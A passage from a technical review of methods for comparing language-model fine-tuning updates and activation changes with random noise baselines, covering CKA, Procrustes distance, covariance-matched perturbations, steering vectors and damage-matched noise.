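Here Y is the layer's output and α_W is the alignment of the weights. The ratio α_ΔW/α_W starts near √n and quickly falls to about 1, so for most of training, a step that changes a matrix by 0.1% changes its output by roughly 0.1%. Noise doesn't follow this rule, because its alignment stays at 1/√n. If the trained weights had twice that alignment, noise with 10% of their norm would change the output by 5%.

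These measurements are of single steps, but a fine-tuning update is the sum of thousands. Consistent parts of the steps add up and inconsistent parts partly cancel, so the amplification ratio of the whole update could be quite different. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) tracks the accumulated alignment of the weights on a logarithmic scale, where 0.5 corresponds to independent random weights and 1 to perfect alignment. The values were mostly between these two and kept changing during training.

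### Shifts in weak directions after an edit

A change can be small compared with the whole activation vector and still be large in directions where the activations hardly vary. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, use this to explain why direct edits damage reasoning. They collect a layer's activations on N inputs, find their principal directions and the singular value s_k of each, and compare the shift c_k along direction k with the activations' typical size there:

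R_k = √N · |c_k| / s_k

When R_k is above 1, the shift is larger than the normal variation in that direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single edit often pushed R_k above 1 in many directions. After 1,000 successive edits with MEMIT, a method that computes weight changes by formula, the largest R_k values in layer 30 were in the directions with the smallest singular values.

Norm-matched noise would give the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't distinguish an edit from noise. The noise changes the output by the same expected amount in every direction (ignoring the activation function that follows), so R_k rises as s_k falls. Ren and colleagues make the related point that their theorem concerns relative fragility and doesn't assume that the weak directions carry meaning. Counting the directions with R_k above 1 and comparing that count with the same count for noise would distinguish an edit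 from noise.

The weakest directions may also be partly numerical error. In layer 30, the largest singular value is 128 million times the smallest, but 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits. Unless the calculation used higher precision, the smallest singular values could be rounding errors. Leaving out such directions would make R_k more reliable.

### From layer to layer

A transformer carries a vector for each token, called the residual stream, through all of its blocks. Each block reads this vector, usually after a normalisation step that sets the vector's length, and adds its own output to the stream. When an update changes one block's output, the stream carries that change to every later block.

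*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) splits the change in a layer's output into two main parts. With h for the layer's original input, the change before the activation function is approximately

ΔW·h + W·Δh

The first part comes from the layer's own update and the second from changes in earlier layers. The approximation drops the product ΔW·Δh, which is negligible if both changes are small. This product could be as large as the other two parts for the satellite-image models in the last section, where some updates were larger than the weights.

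*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) shows that if all the changes are small, the layers' contributions add up at the output. Random errors from different layers are nearly perpendicular, so ℓ errors of equal length d add up to a length of about d√ℓ. After 24 blocks, the total is about 4.9d, compared with 24d if the errors all pointed the same way. Training adjusts all the layers together, so the contributions of a real update may well line up better than those of noise. Matching the norm in each matrix doesn't correct for this.

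The residual stream also grows with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that its mean norm rises from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31 of LLaMA-3.2-1B. The standard release of that model has only 16 blocks, so the figures may belong to a larger model. If the stream grows a hundredfold while the error grows by a factor of √32, or about 5.7, the relative error shrinks by a factor of about 18, so a plot of relative change would fall with depth even though the absolute change rises.

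Even this leaves out how each block responds to errors in its input. According to *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), normalisation shrinks an error of fixed size more when the stream vector is longer, while the next weight matrix can multiply the error by up to that matrix's spectral norm. These shrinking and stretching factors alternate through the network, and theory doesn't determine whether their product is above or below 1. In one experiment in *Chaos in reason* (2026), a small disturbance of the input grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last ones, rather than following a √ℓ curve. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) likewise found that later layers damp a vector added to the stream.

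The kind of error also matters. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the weights in language models with random values that preserved their ranking by size, from smallest to largest. Doing this in just two blocks raised perplexity more than 100,000-fold, unless the new weights also had the original mean and variance. The paper argues that offsets build up through the residual stream because the usual normalisation step corrects errors of scale but doesn't subtract the mean. Shuffling an update's entries preserves their mean, so a shuffled update can have a systematic offset, unlike Gaussian noise. This is another reason to flip the signs as well.

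The same disturbance can also have different effects at different stages of training. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, skipped one block at a time in Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured how far the next-word probabilities moved. They then compared the model early and late in training, with the missing contribution rescaled to the same size relative to the stream. Averaged over four sizes, the late model responded about 9% less, although it responded more to the smallest disturbance and less to the two largest. A baseline measured on one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for another, with errors in opposite directions for small and large updates.

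The baseline depth profile therefore has to be measured. The procedure from the first section works here too, using the mean squared difference between the changed model's stream and the base model's after every block, on the same inputs. Dividing the value for the real update by the average for the noise gives an amplification ratio at each depth. This ratio includes changes inherited from earlier layers, and changing only one layer at a time separates out the local effects.

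The comparison here should use the mean squared activation change rather than the average change. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) averages the activation change from a useful weight update over many examples and treats the result as a candidate steering vector, a vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. But noise also gives a nonzero average when the inputs share a common component μ. In a single layer, the expected squared length of that average shift is F²‖μ‖²/n, so a consistent shift alone does not show that an update is more than noise.

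### CKA and Procrustes distance

Many studies compare activations with measures that ignore some kinds of change. Let X and Y hold a layer's activations before and after fine-tuning, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted. Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

A CKA value of 1 means that the inputs have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both cases. In a typical use of CKA, *SliceFine* (2025) compares each layer before and after fine-tuning on language tasks and takes a high value as a sign of small adjustments.

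To compute the Procrustes distance, researchers rescale X and Y to a Frobenius norm of 1, rotate Y to fit X as closely as possible, and take the Frobenius norm of the difference between them. The distance ranges from 0 to √2.

Neither measure responds to a rotation or a uniform rescaling of the activations. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports cosine similarity alongside CKA because a rotation could lower the cosine while leaving CKA near 1. Rotating a layer's activations can still ruin the network's output unless the later weights rotate with them, because the next layer's weights are tuned to particular directions.

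CKA also gives most of its weight to the strongest directions. Suppose X has two uncorrelated columns with 90% and 10% of the energy, and fine-tuning replaces the weaker one with something unrelated of equal size. A tenth of the representation has been lost, but CKA falls by only 0.012, to 0.81/0.82 = 0.988. The Procrustes distance is √0.2 = 0.45. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found the same weakness in the language model BERT. Its tests deleted principal components from a layer, weakest first, and compared the result with the original. Nearly all the components had to be deleted before the CKA distance exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

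A low CKA doesn't always mean a loss of function either. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) joined the first part of one network to the last part of another with a trained connecting layer. Penalising CKA during that training produced a connection with low CKA and high accuracy.

CKA and Procrustes distance also depend on the number of inputs, and with too few inputs they can make unrelated representations look similar. For two unrelated Gaussian representations with D dimensions and N inputs, CKA is about D/(N + D). With 768 dimensions and 290 inputs, CKA is about 0.73 and the Procrustes distance is at most about 0.45. Real activations vary mainly along fewer than D directions, which reduces this bias by an amount that differs between layers. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022) notes that a single CKA score is hard to interpret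 and proposes networks trained on random labels as a reference.

### Billa's 240 fine-tuning runs

Several studies have reported that fine-tuning changes later layers more than early ones. This may simply be because later layers are closer to the output and receive larger updates. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested this explanation with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, which ranged from about 110 million to 6.9 billion weights. Most were transformers, but one was a recurrent network and one was a state-space model, both of which pass information along a sequence without attention.

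For each run, Billa fed 290 fixed inputs through the network before and after fine-tuning and measured the Procrustes distance and the change in CKA at seven depths. The slope of a straight line fitted to the seven values is positive if the change tends to grow towards the output. Of the 240 runs, 190 used one of five standard training set-ups on the nine main models, and the slope was positive by both measures in 189 of these. The exception was a run on CodeGen, a model for program code, with a slope of −0.03. Repeats with other random seeds and with Wikipedia sentences as inputs gave similar results, as did 12 standard runs on six larger models.

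The fitted slope can be positive even when the distance rises and then falls with depth. When Pythia-160m was trained with SimCSE, an objective that pulls together the representations of two copies of a sentence, the slope was 0.418, but the Procrustes distance rose from 0.13 near the input to 1.18 at 40% of the depth, then fell to 0.57 at the output.

To test the role of update size, Billa repeated the training on five models with a control called equal-step. After every optimizer step, the control rescales each layer's update so that ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ is 0.001. The table shows the Procrustes slopes under standard training, then under equal-step. In sequential blocks the MLP receives the output of attention, while in parallel blocks both receive the same stream. Barlow Twins, like SimCSE, is a contrastive objective, which compares copies of the same input.

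| Model | Blocks | Predicting words | Filling in spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.234 → 0.239 | 0.546 → 0.668 | 0.639 → 0.666 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 → −0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
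| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

The slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks and in 2 of 8 with parallel blocks. The parallel count would be 3 if it included Pythia's slope of 0.018, which Billa leaves out here but includes when reporting that the two language-modelling objectives kept a positive slope in 7 of 8 cases outside BERT.

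The difference between block types did not persist in larger models. For word prediction under equal-step, the slope was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, so the parallel model now had the steeper profile. This comparison rests on one run per model. Billa concludes that the rise towards the output has a mixture of causes, which depend on architecture, objective and scale.

Some of the slopes are hard to interpret without the underlying values. For BERT-base with masked-word prediction, the slope fell only slightly, from 0.265 under standard training to 0.238 under equal-step. But the output changed five times as much as the earliest depth did under standard training (0.330 against 0.066), and only 1.75 times as much under equal-step (0.512 against 0.292). Equal-step therefore removed most of the relative difference between early and late layers. The slope doesn't show this because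 every layer changed more under equal-step.

In the contrastive cases, some profiles were close to the ceiling. With SimCSE under equal-step, Pythia's Procrustes distance was between 1.08 and 1.20 at every depth, so the slope of −0.106 mostly reflects a network that had changed almost completely. Billa suggests this happens because these objectives send almost no gradient to the early layers of models that read from left to right, and equal-step magnifies that small gradient into updates that are mostly noise.

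The two measures also place the change in different layers. By CKA, 98–100% of the change in GPT-2 and OPT was in the final layer, compared with 37–57% in BERT and similar models. But in OPT's equal-step run on word prediction, the Procrustes distance at 90% of the depth was 0.257, while the CKA change there was 0.001. A few dominant directions in the middle layers could produce this gap, as in the two-column example. The claim that OPT adapts almost entirely in its last layer therefore depends heavily on using CKA.

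### Equal-step is not a random baseline

Equal-step changes the size of each layer's update but keeps its trained direction. If a slope remains, it does not come from larger steps in later layers, but it could still come from the trained directions or from changes accumulating through depth. Norm-matched noise removes the trained directions, so it shows how much of the profile can come from update size and accumulation together.

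Accumulation alone could explain the slope that remains in BERT under equal-step. BERT normalises the stream after each addition, so the stream doesn't keep growing. If its blocks added independent errors of equal size, the change after ℓ blocks would be proportional to √ℓ, and would grow by a factor of about 3.2 between a tenth of the depth and the output. The factor that remained under equal-step was smaller, at 1.75. The slope is therefore not yet evidence that BERT's later layers have a special role in fine-tuning, although the √ℓ rule is too crude to settle the question.

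Equal-step doesn't fully equalise size either, because it fixes the length of each step and not the total distance. Over 15,625 steps, each 0.1% of the norm of its weights, a layer would move about 15.6 times that norm if every step pointed the same way (ignoring growth in the weights), but only 0.125 times if the steps pointed in unrelated directions. Layers with consistent gradients can therefore still get much larger updates. Matching noise to each layer's total update would control for this difference in size.

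No published study seems to have made that comparison, though several have done parts of it. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds Gaussian noise whose norm is 0.9–2.5% of each layer's to measure how much a pretrained model's performance degrades. Altaf measured how norm-matched noise affects accuracy and perplexity. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares hidden states before and after fine-tuning to show that penalising changes in the leading singular directions preserves those states better than ordinary fine-tuning does. Yoshihara and Hamade measured how weight noise changes activations, but they did so to match one noise scheme to another.

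The measurement would help explain Altaf's result for Qwen3-0.6B, where noise ruined the model's arithmetic and the real update of the same size did not. The real update may move the activations less, with an amplification ratio below 1 in most layers. Or it may move them as much or more, but in directions that do little harm in later layers or that those layers use. Noise rescaled to cause the same activation change as the real update should do much less harm than the original noise in the first case, but still more harm than the real update in the second.

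## Random vectors as a baseline for a change in activations

Instead of putting noise in the weights, a researcher can add a random vector directly to a hidden state, which is the activation vector for one token at one layer. Let h be the base model's hidden state for some input and h′ the tuned model's. The change is δ = h′ − h, and its simplest random counterpart is

r = ‖δ‖ · g / ‖g‖

where g has independent Gaussian entries. This r is as long as δ and equally likely to point in any direction, so researchers call it uniform or isotropic.

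The researcher then runs the rest of the network once from h + δ and once from h + r, and compares how far the output moves in each case. The usual measure is the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the original next-word probabilities p and the changed ones q are the same.

### Why uniform directions are a weak baseline

A uniform vector, whose direction is drawn uniformly at random in D dimensions, has on average 1/D of its squared length along each of D perpendicular directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If 50 of a layer's 768 directions held 90% of the variance, a uniform vector would have on average only 6.5% of its squared length in those 50 directions, while the difference between two real activations would have about 90%. The later layers were trained on real activations, so they probably did not become very sensitive to directions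 in which activations hardly vary.

For a short vector v, the KL divergence is roughly ½vᵀMv, where the matrix M records how sensitive the next-word probabilities are to each direction. Let C be the covariance matrix of real activations at that layer. A uniform vector of length ε then gives an average KL of

ε² · trM / (2D)

and a vector of the same length drawn with covariance C gives about

ε² · tr(MC) / (2 · trC)

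The second value is larger than the first whenever the model is more sensitive in the directions where activations vary most. Dividing the second by the first gives D · tr(MC) / (trM · trC), which has the same form as the amplification ratio for weight updates. The algebra doesn't guarantee that this ratio is above 1, so it had to be measured.

### How the baseline changed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. The reconstruction SAE(x) lies at some distance ε from the original activation x. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) compared the effect of replacing x with SAE(x) to that of replacing it with a uniformly random point at the same distance from x. On two million tokens in GPT-2 small, the KL divergence between the model's original and altered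 outputs was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the reconstruction as with the random point, depending on the layer. For autoencoders trained on attention outputs, the factor was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee checked two simple explanations. The first is that reconstructions tend to be shorter than the originals, but shortening x to match without changing its direction had almost no effect. The second is that errors at neighbouring tokens might reinforce each other, whereas random vectors are independent. But when he changed the activation at only one token, the KL at that token was still more than twice the value for a random vector.

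He also suspected that the baseline contributes to the gap. In his example, activations lie in 500 of 1,000 dimensions, and the other 500 have little effect on the model's output. A uniformly random vector has about half of its squared length in those other dimensions, so a short one causes about half the KL of an equally long vector inside the first 500. To explain the whole gap, 55–78% of the dimensions would need to have no effect on the output.

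Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, replaced the uniform vector with a more realistic one. They drew a random activation z from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real activations, and moved x towards it, along z − x. They compared this with moving x towards y, the activation from an unrelated text, along y − x. They dropped uniform directions because these had much less effect than either move.

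When they turned x towards z at constant length, the KL barely changed until an angle of about 40°. This plateau ended earlier when they moved x towards y instead. There was no plateau when they started from a random activation rather than a real one.

They attributed both findings to error correction. A network that stores more concepts than it has dimensions must work despite some interference between them, so later layers may suppress small disturbances. A random move spreads over many concepts, so the disturbance to each stays below the threshold for escaping suppression. A move towards a real activation concentrates on fewer concepts and crosses that threshold sooner.

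*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on 1,000 prompts, using the distance between final-layer activations instead of KL. This distance rose most steeply at an average length of 20.6 towards real activations and 26.2 towards random ones. The standard deviation was about 5 for both, so the two distributions overlap a good deal.

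### The original activation as a confound

Both of these directions subtract x. If z is perpendicular to x and equally long, z − x has a cosine of −0.71 with x, and half of its squared length comes from the −x term. A uniform random vector has almost no component along x. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argue in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that subtracting x makes z − x an unfair baseline for directions that don't remove x. They connect this to an earlier finding by Lindsey that deleting a feature from an activation changes the output much more than doubling it.

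To fix this, they take the difference between two other activations. The table lists the five directions they compared. They rescaled each one to the chosen perturbation length.

| Direction | Formula | Contains −x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isotropic random | g | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | z − x | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | z₁ − z₂ | No |
| Real difference | y − x | Yes |
| Real mixture | y₁ − y₂ | No |

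The covariance-matched mixture has mean zero, because the means of z₁ and z₂ cancel, and its covariance is 2C. After rescaling, it is the same as a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance C, which a researcher can get by multiplying g by the square root of C.

Lee and Heimersheim applied these directions at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, on about two million tokens and at lengths up to 101 (two real activations at that layer are 81.6 apart on average). Both differences raised the KL more than the corresponding mixtures. The covariance-matched mixture raised it nearly as much as the real mixture and more than isotropic vectors, which supports the argument about sensitivity. When x is left out, covariance therefore seems to account for most of the contrast between real and isotropic directions, at least for the average KL.

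Heimersheim has since added a note to the 2024 post saying that he is less confident in the result on sensitive directions. Subtracting x can't fully explain that result, because both y − x and z − x subtract x, so what replaces x must matter too. Moving from x along y − x eventually reaches y, which the model produces for some text, while z is usually not an activation that the model produces for any text.

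The new baseline also removed most of Gurnee's gap. SAE errors generally gave about the same KL as the mixtures, and nearly the same at layer 6, though the match varied considerably between layers. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) slightly overstates this result by describing the effect as having disappeared. Individual SAE features all had more effect than isotropic vectors, but some had less effect than the covariance-matched mixture.

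A direction can still have more effect than covariance-matched random vectors. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) tested contrastive directions, such as the mean activation for Mandarin text minus the mean for English, in three models with up to nine billion weights. These had much more effect than random directions or SAE features of the same length. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* used mixtures of several contrastive directions as a tighter baseline and found in six models that the unmixed directions still had more effect. A mixture lies in the same subspace as the directions it combines, so neither the subspace nor the general variance of the activations can explain that difference.

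### Why one length is not enough

When the effect of a direction stays flat and then rises with length, which of two directions has the larger effect can depend on the length used to compare them. Suppose direction P has no effect up to length 20, after which the KL rises by 0.01 per unit of length. Direction Q has no effect up to length 50, after which the KL rises by 0.05 per unit.

| Length | KL along P | KL along Q |
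| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 57.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

At length 10, both vectors are too short to leave the plateau, so a researcher would find no difference between P and Q and might wrongly conclude that the real change is no different from noise. At length 40, Q looks harmless, but at length 80 it does more than twice as much damage as P.

Lee and Heimersheim measured something close to this with end-to-end autoencoders, which learn to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. The KL curves for these autoencoders' errors stay low until a length of about 50 and then rise sharply, while the curves for ordinary autoencoders' errors follow the covariance-matched curve fairly closely. Comparing at length 40 would therefore make the end-to-end errors look much milder than comparing at a length well past 50.

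The plateau also depends on the model and the layer. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved the last token's activation from its value A in one prompt to its value B in another, and measured

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where F(X) is the final-layer activation when the rest of the network runs from X, and α goes from 0 to 1. With unrelated prompts, d stayed flat, jumped and then flattened again. The jump was sharper in larger models of the OLMo and Qwen2 families, and it sharpened during the training of OLMo. In untrained models the curve was close to a straight line.

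Fine-tuning doesn't always change the curve much. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025) found almost the same curves in GPT-2 Large and in a version fine-tuned to work without its normalisation layers. It also traced the plateaus to the MLP blocks and showed that they flatten gradually as the disturbance passes through more layers. A vector added early therefore has a wider plateau than one added late, so the random and real vectors have to be added at the same layer to be comparable.

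Even when two changes have the same length and are made at the same layer, which one has the larger effect can depend on the output measure. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compared turning an activation with changing its length in Pythia models of 410 million to 1.4 billion weights. Turning it did up to 42.9 times as much damage to the language-modelling loss, but changing its length did more damage to accuracy on subject–verb agreement, by up to 21.1%. This pattern did not hold in other architectures. A vector with a uniformly random direction is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding it mostly turns the activation. It is therefore a poor control for a real change that mainly lengthens or shortens the activation.

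### The baseline for a training update

For a fine-tuned model, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Run the base and tuned models on the same inputs, and record h and δ at one layer.
2. Estimate C from the base model's activations, using many more tokens than the layer has dimensions. Giglemiani and colleagues used 32,000 activations for GPT-2's 768 dimensions.
3. Draw g and compute r = ‖δ‖ · √C g / ‖√C g‖.
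4. Run the base model's remaining layers from h + δ and from h + r, and record the KL for each.
5. Repeat with both vectors multiplied by several factors, for example from 0.25 to 4, and with fresh draws of g.

At a factor of 1, h + δ equals the tuned model's hidden state, so step 4 measures how the base model's later layers respond to that state. The tuned model's later layers may have adapted to the shift and may respond differently.

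The confound from subtracting x can reappear here. If fine-tuning shortens the activations, δ contains part of −h, which r mostly lacks. One remedy is to keep the component of δ along h and randomise only the direction of the rest, keeping its length. Each token can have its own r, or all tokens can share one. If δ is nearly the same at every token, a shared r is the fairer control, because the effects of independent vectors can partly cancel when attention combines tokens.

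### What narrow fine-tuning leaves in the activations

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had trained to have a known quirk. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others gave bad advice or kept a secret word in a guessing game, and one favoured cats after training on number sequences.

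For each model, they averaged δ at the middle layer over 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the quirk, with a separate average, δ̄, for each of the first five tokens. They then used Patchscope, which inserts a vector such as δ̄ into a prompt that makes the model name the words the vector corresponds to. They also steered the tuned model by adding a multiple of δ̄ to its hidden state at every token while it wrote an answer.

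Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words from Patchscope were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. In the cat-loving model, these words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, a model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with a baking method. A GPT-5 agent that had these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent with 50 prompts but no activation results.

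The baselines for Patchscope were the average activations of the base and tuned models, and the baseline for steering was unsteered text. Random vectors are less necessary here than in the KL experiments, where almost any long enough vector will raise the KL. A random vector is unlikely to produce recipes.

A random baseline does matter in their test of whether δ̄ affects the loss. They replaced the tuned model's activation along δ̄ with the base model's and left all other directions alone:

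h̃ = Ph + (I − P)h′, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

If the model has overfitted to its narrow data, this should raise the loss on the fine-tuning data and lower it on ordinary text. Minder and colleagues rejected uniform directions as a control because such vectors may have trivially small effects. They instead used 64 differences, each between two activations of the base model on chat data. This applies Lee and Heimersheim's real mixture to a fine-tuned model.

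On the fine-tuning data, replacing the component along δ̄ clearly raised the loss in all three models tested, while the control directions generally had effects near zero. Uniform vectors had even smaller effects. On ordinary text, the loss fell in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2, as predicted, but rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B. The controls raised Gemma's loss by a similar amount, so this rise is little evidence about δ̄ itself. Minder and colleagues suggest that Gemma's activations had moved so far during fine-tuning that mixing in the base model's values along any direction was disruptive.

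These controls match the kind of direction but not the size of the change. The replacement moves h′ only by the component of δ along the chosen direction. For δ̄, that component is most of δ if δ is consistent across inputs. For a uniform random direction in 2,048 dimensions, it is typically about 1/45 of the length of δ, and the real mixtures are probably in between. Part of the gap may therefore come from size. Moving h′ the same distance along each control direction as along δ̄ would remove the size difference. Size is a less likely explanation for the lower loss on ordinary text, because a larger random change would rarely improve a model's predictions.

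The traces depend heavily on how narrow the fine-tuning data are. Adding one sample of ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened them considerably, and with two ordinary samples per fine-tuning sample, steering came close to its baseline in all three models. Llama lost its traces with the smallest amount of ordinary text, but it also learned the false facts less well. Broad training for chat left little or no trace, so these results don't represent fine-tuning in general.

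### Random steering vectors

*Recoverable but Not Stationary* compares steering vectors with random vectors of the same norm at the same layer. Its steering vectors came from random weight changes, not fine-tuning. The procedure sampled Gaussian changes to the weights, kept those that most improved task performance on one set of examples, and averaged the activation shifts they caused on a second set. It then added this average to the unchanged model's hidden states and measured accuracy on a third set.

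The 14 variants covered four models and three tasks, some in more than one version. The table shows six of the variants, with gains in percentage points.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Gain, steering vector | Gain, random vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, BoolQ | 59.0% | +10.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, HellaSwag | 42.0% | +2.7 | −6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BoolQ | 72.3% | +6.2 | 0.0 |
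| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 84.8% | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-7B, BoolQ | 77.0% | +1.2 | −3.9 |
| OLMo-7B, HellaSwag | 53.1% | +0.4 | 0.0 |

The paper counts 9 of the 14 as wins over the random vector but doesn't give a criterion. The steering vector is ahead in all 14, and by more than two points in 9 of them, so the criterion may have been a lead of more than two points.

The control is necessary because, as the first row shows, a random vector achieved more than half of the largest gain in the experiment. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, so a vector that only shifts the balance between the two answers can raise accuracy without improving the model's understanding of the questions. Some gains also came with losses on other tasks. In OLMo-7B, the score rose by 1.2 points on BoolQ but fell by an average of 17 points on the other tasks.

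Random vectors matched only in norm are open to the same objection as Gurnee's baseline. The steering vectors are averages of shifts that the network itself produced, so they probably lie in directions that later layers respond to, whether or not the weight changes that caused the shifts were useful. A closer control would apply the same procedure to weight changes that were not selected for being helpful, so that its average shift would differ from the steering vectors only in that selection.

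The paper also tested an actual training update, a single gradient step on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The resulting activation shift had a cosine of about 0.58, at layers 19 and 20, with a steering vector built separately from true and false statements. Two uniform vectors in that model's 896 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√896, or 0.03, so 0.58 looks enormous. For two covariance-matched vectors, the typical cosine is roughly

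√tr(C²) / trC

which is 1 divided by the square root of the activations' participation ratio. If the ratio were 10, the typical cosine would be 0.32, and if it were 3, it would be 0.58. Whether the match between the two vectors is remarkable therefore depends on how concentrated the activations are at those layers.

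## Matching the damage instead of the norm

Norm-matched noise can damage a network much more or much less than the real update does. In Altaf's test, the noise ruined Qwen3-0.6B's GSM8K score, while the real update improved it. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), Atul Anand used LoRA to write 1,000 new facts into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The edits raised the model's perplexity from 9.80 to 28.96, but norm-matched noise raised it only to 9.90.

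In both cases the comparison is between a working network and a damaged one, and almost anything that depends on competence will differ between them. The alternative is to match the effect instead, rescaling the noise until it does as much damage as the real update, even if their norms then differ.

### Which effect to match

Let N be the norm-matched noise, s a scale factor, and D(s) the damage to the base model when sN is added to its weights. If the real update does damage D*, the matched scale s* is the one for which D(s*) = D*. If s* is 3, the noise has to be three times as large as the update to do the same damage.

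Perplexity on ordinary text is a convenient choice for D because it changes smoothly and takes little data to measure precisely. But it also counts intended changes as damage. Post-training raised Qwen3-0.6B's perplexity on Wikipedia more than noise of the same norm did, so noise would have to be larger than the update to match its perplexity. The update improved the GSM8K score, so noise could match it there only if the noise happened to improve the score too.

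KL divergence from the base model, averaged over many texts, avoids this problem because it is never negative. It measures how much the predictions changed, not whether they got worse, so an update that turns the model into a good assistant can have the same KL as noise that makes it produce nonsense.

Benchmark accuracy comes closest to measuring what people mean by a working model, but it often barely changes when noise is added. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added Gaussian noise of increasing size to several models and tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. In the larger models, scores stayed nearly constant up to some noise level and then collapsed. The paper calls the flat region a basin. Measures based on answer probabilities changed smoothly over the same range.

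Accuracy can't determine s* inside a basin, because if an update leaves accuracy unchanged, every noise scale from zero to the edge of the basin matches it. A researcher who picks a very small scale gets a baseline that is easy to beat. The largest matching scale gives the strictest test. A measure smoother than accuracy can also determine which scale to use.

D has to be different from the measure under study. If the two were closely related, matching on D would by construction remove the difference between the training update and the random baseline.

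### Finding the noise scale

The search needs only repeated evaluations of the noisy model:

1. Measure D* for the real update, on texts or questions that play no part in the final comparison.
2. Draw N, matched to the update's norm in each matrix, and keep this draw.
3. Measure D(1). Double s if the damage is too small, or halve it if it is too large, until two successive values of s have D* between them.
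4. Try the geometric mean of those two values and keep the half of the interval that still contains D*. Repeat until the difference is within the measurement error.
5. Compute the measure under study at s*.
6. Repeat with fresh draws, each with its own s*.

Four rounds of step 4 narrow the interval for s from a factor of two to about 4%. KL allows a shortcut because it grows with the square of s while the noise is small. If the noise gives a KL of 0.01 at s = 1 and the real update gives 0.09, the first guess is s = 3. Using one draw throughout the search prevents differences between draws from making the damage seem to fall as s rises.

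A severity curve makes an exact match unnecessary. The researcher adds noise at several scales, records the damage and the measure at each, and plots the measure against the damage. The real update is a single point on the same plot. If that point lies well above the curve, the update affects the measure more than random noise that does the same damage. The curve also shows whether the conclusion would change at a slightly different level of damage, which a single matched point can't show.

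### A thousand edits and the weighing of evidence

A model often has to answer from both its own memory and a retrieved document, and the two may disagree. Anand used a severity curve to study whether editing 1,000 facts changes how the model resolves such conflicts about unedited facts.

Each test question came with a short passage. For a passage c and question q, the score is

M = log P(y_alt | q, c) − log P(y_mem | q, c)

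where y_mem is the answer the unedited model remembers and y_alt is a competing one. Some passages agreed with the remembered answer. The others asserted the competing answer as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or as a false claim with unsupported authority. The main test covered 174 facts that the unedited model knew reliably.

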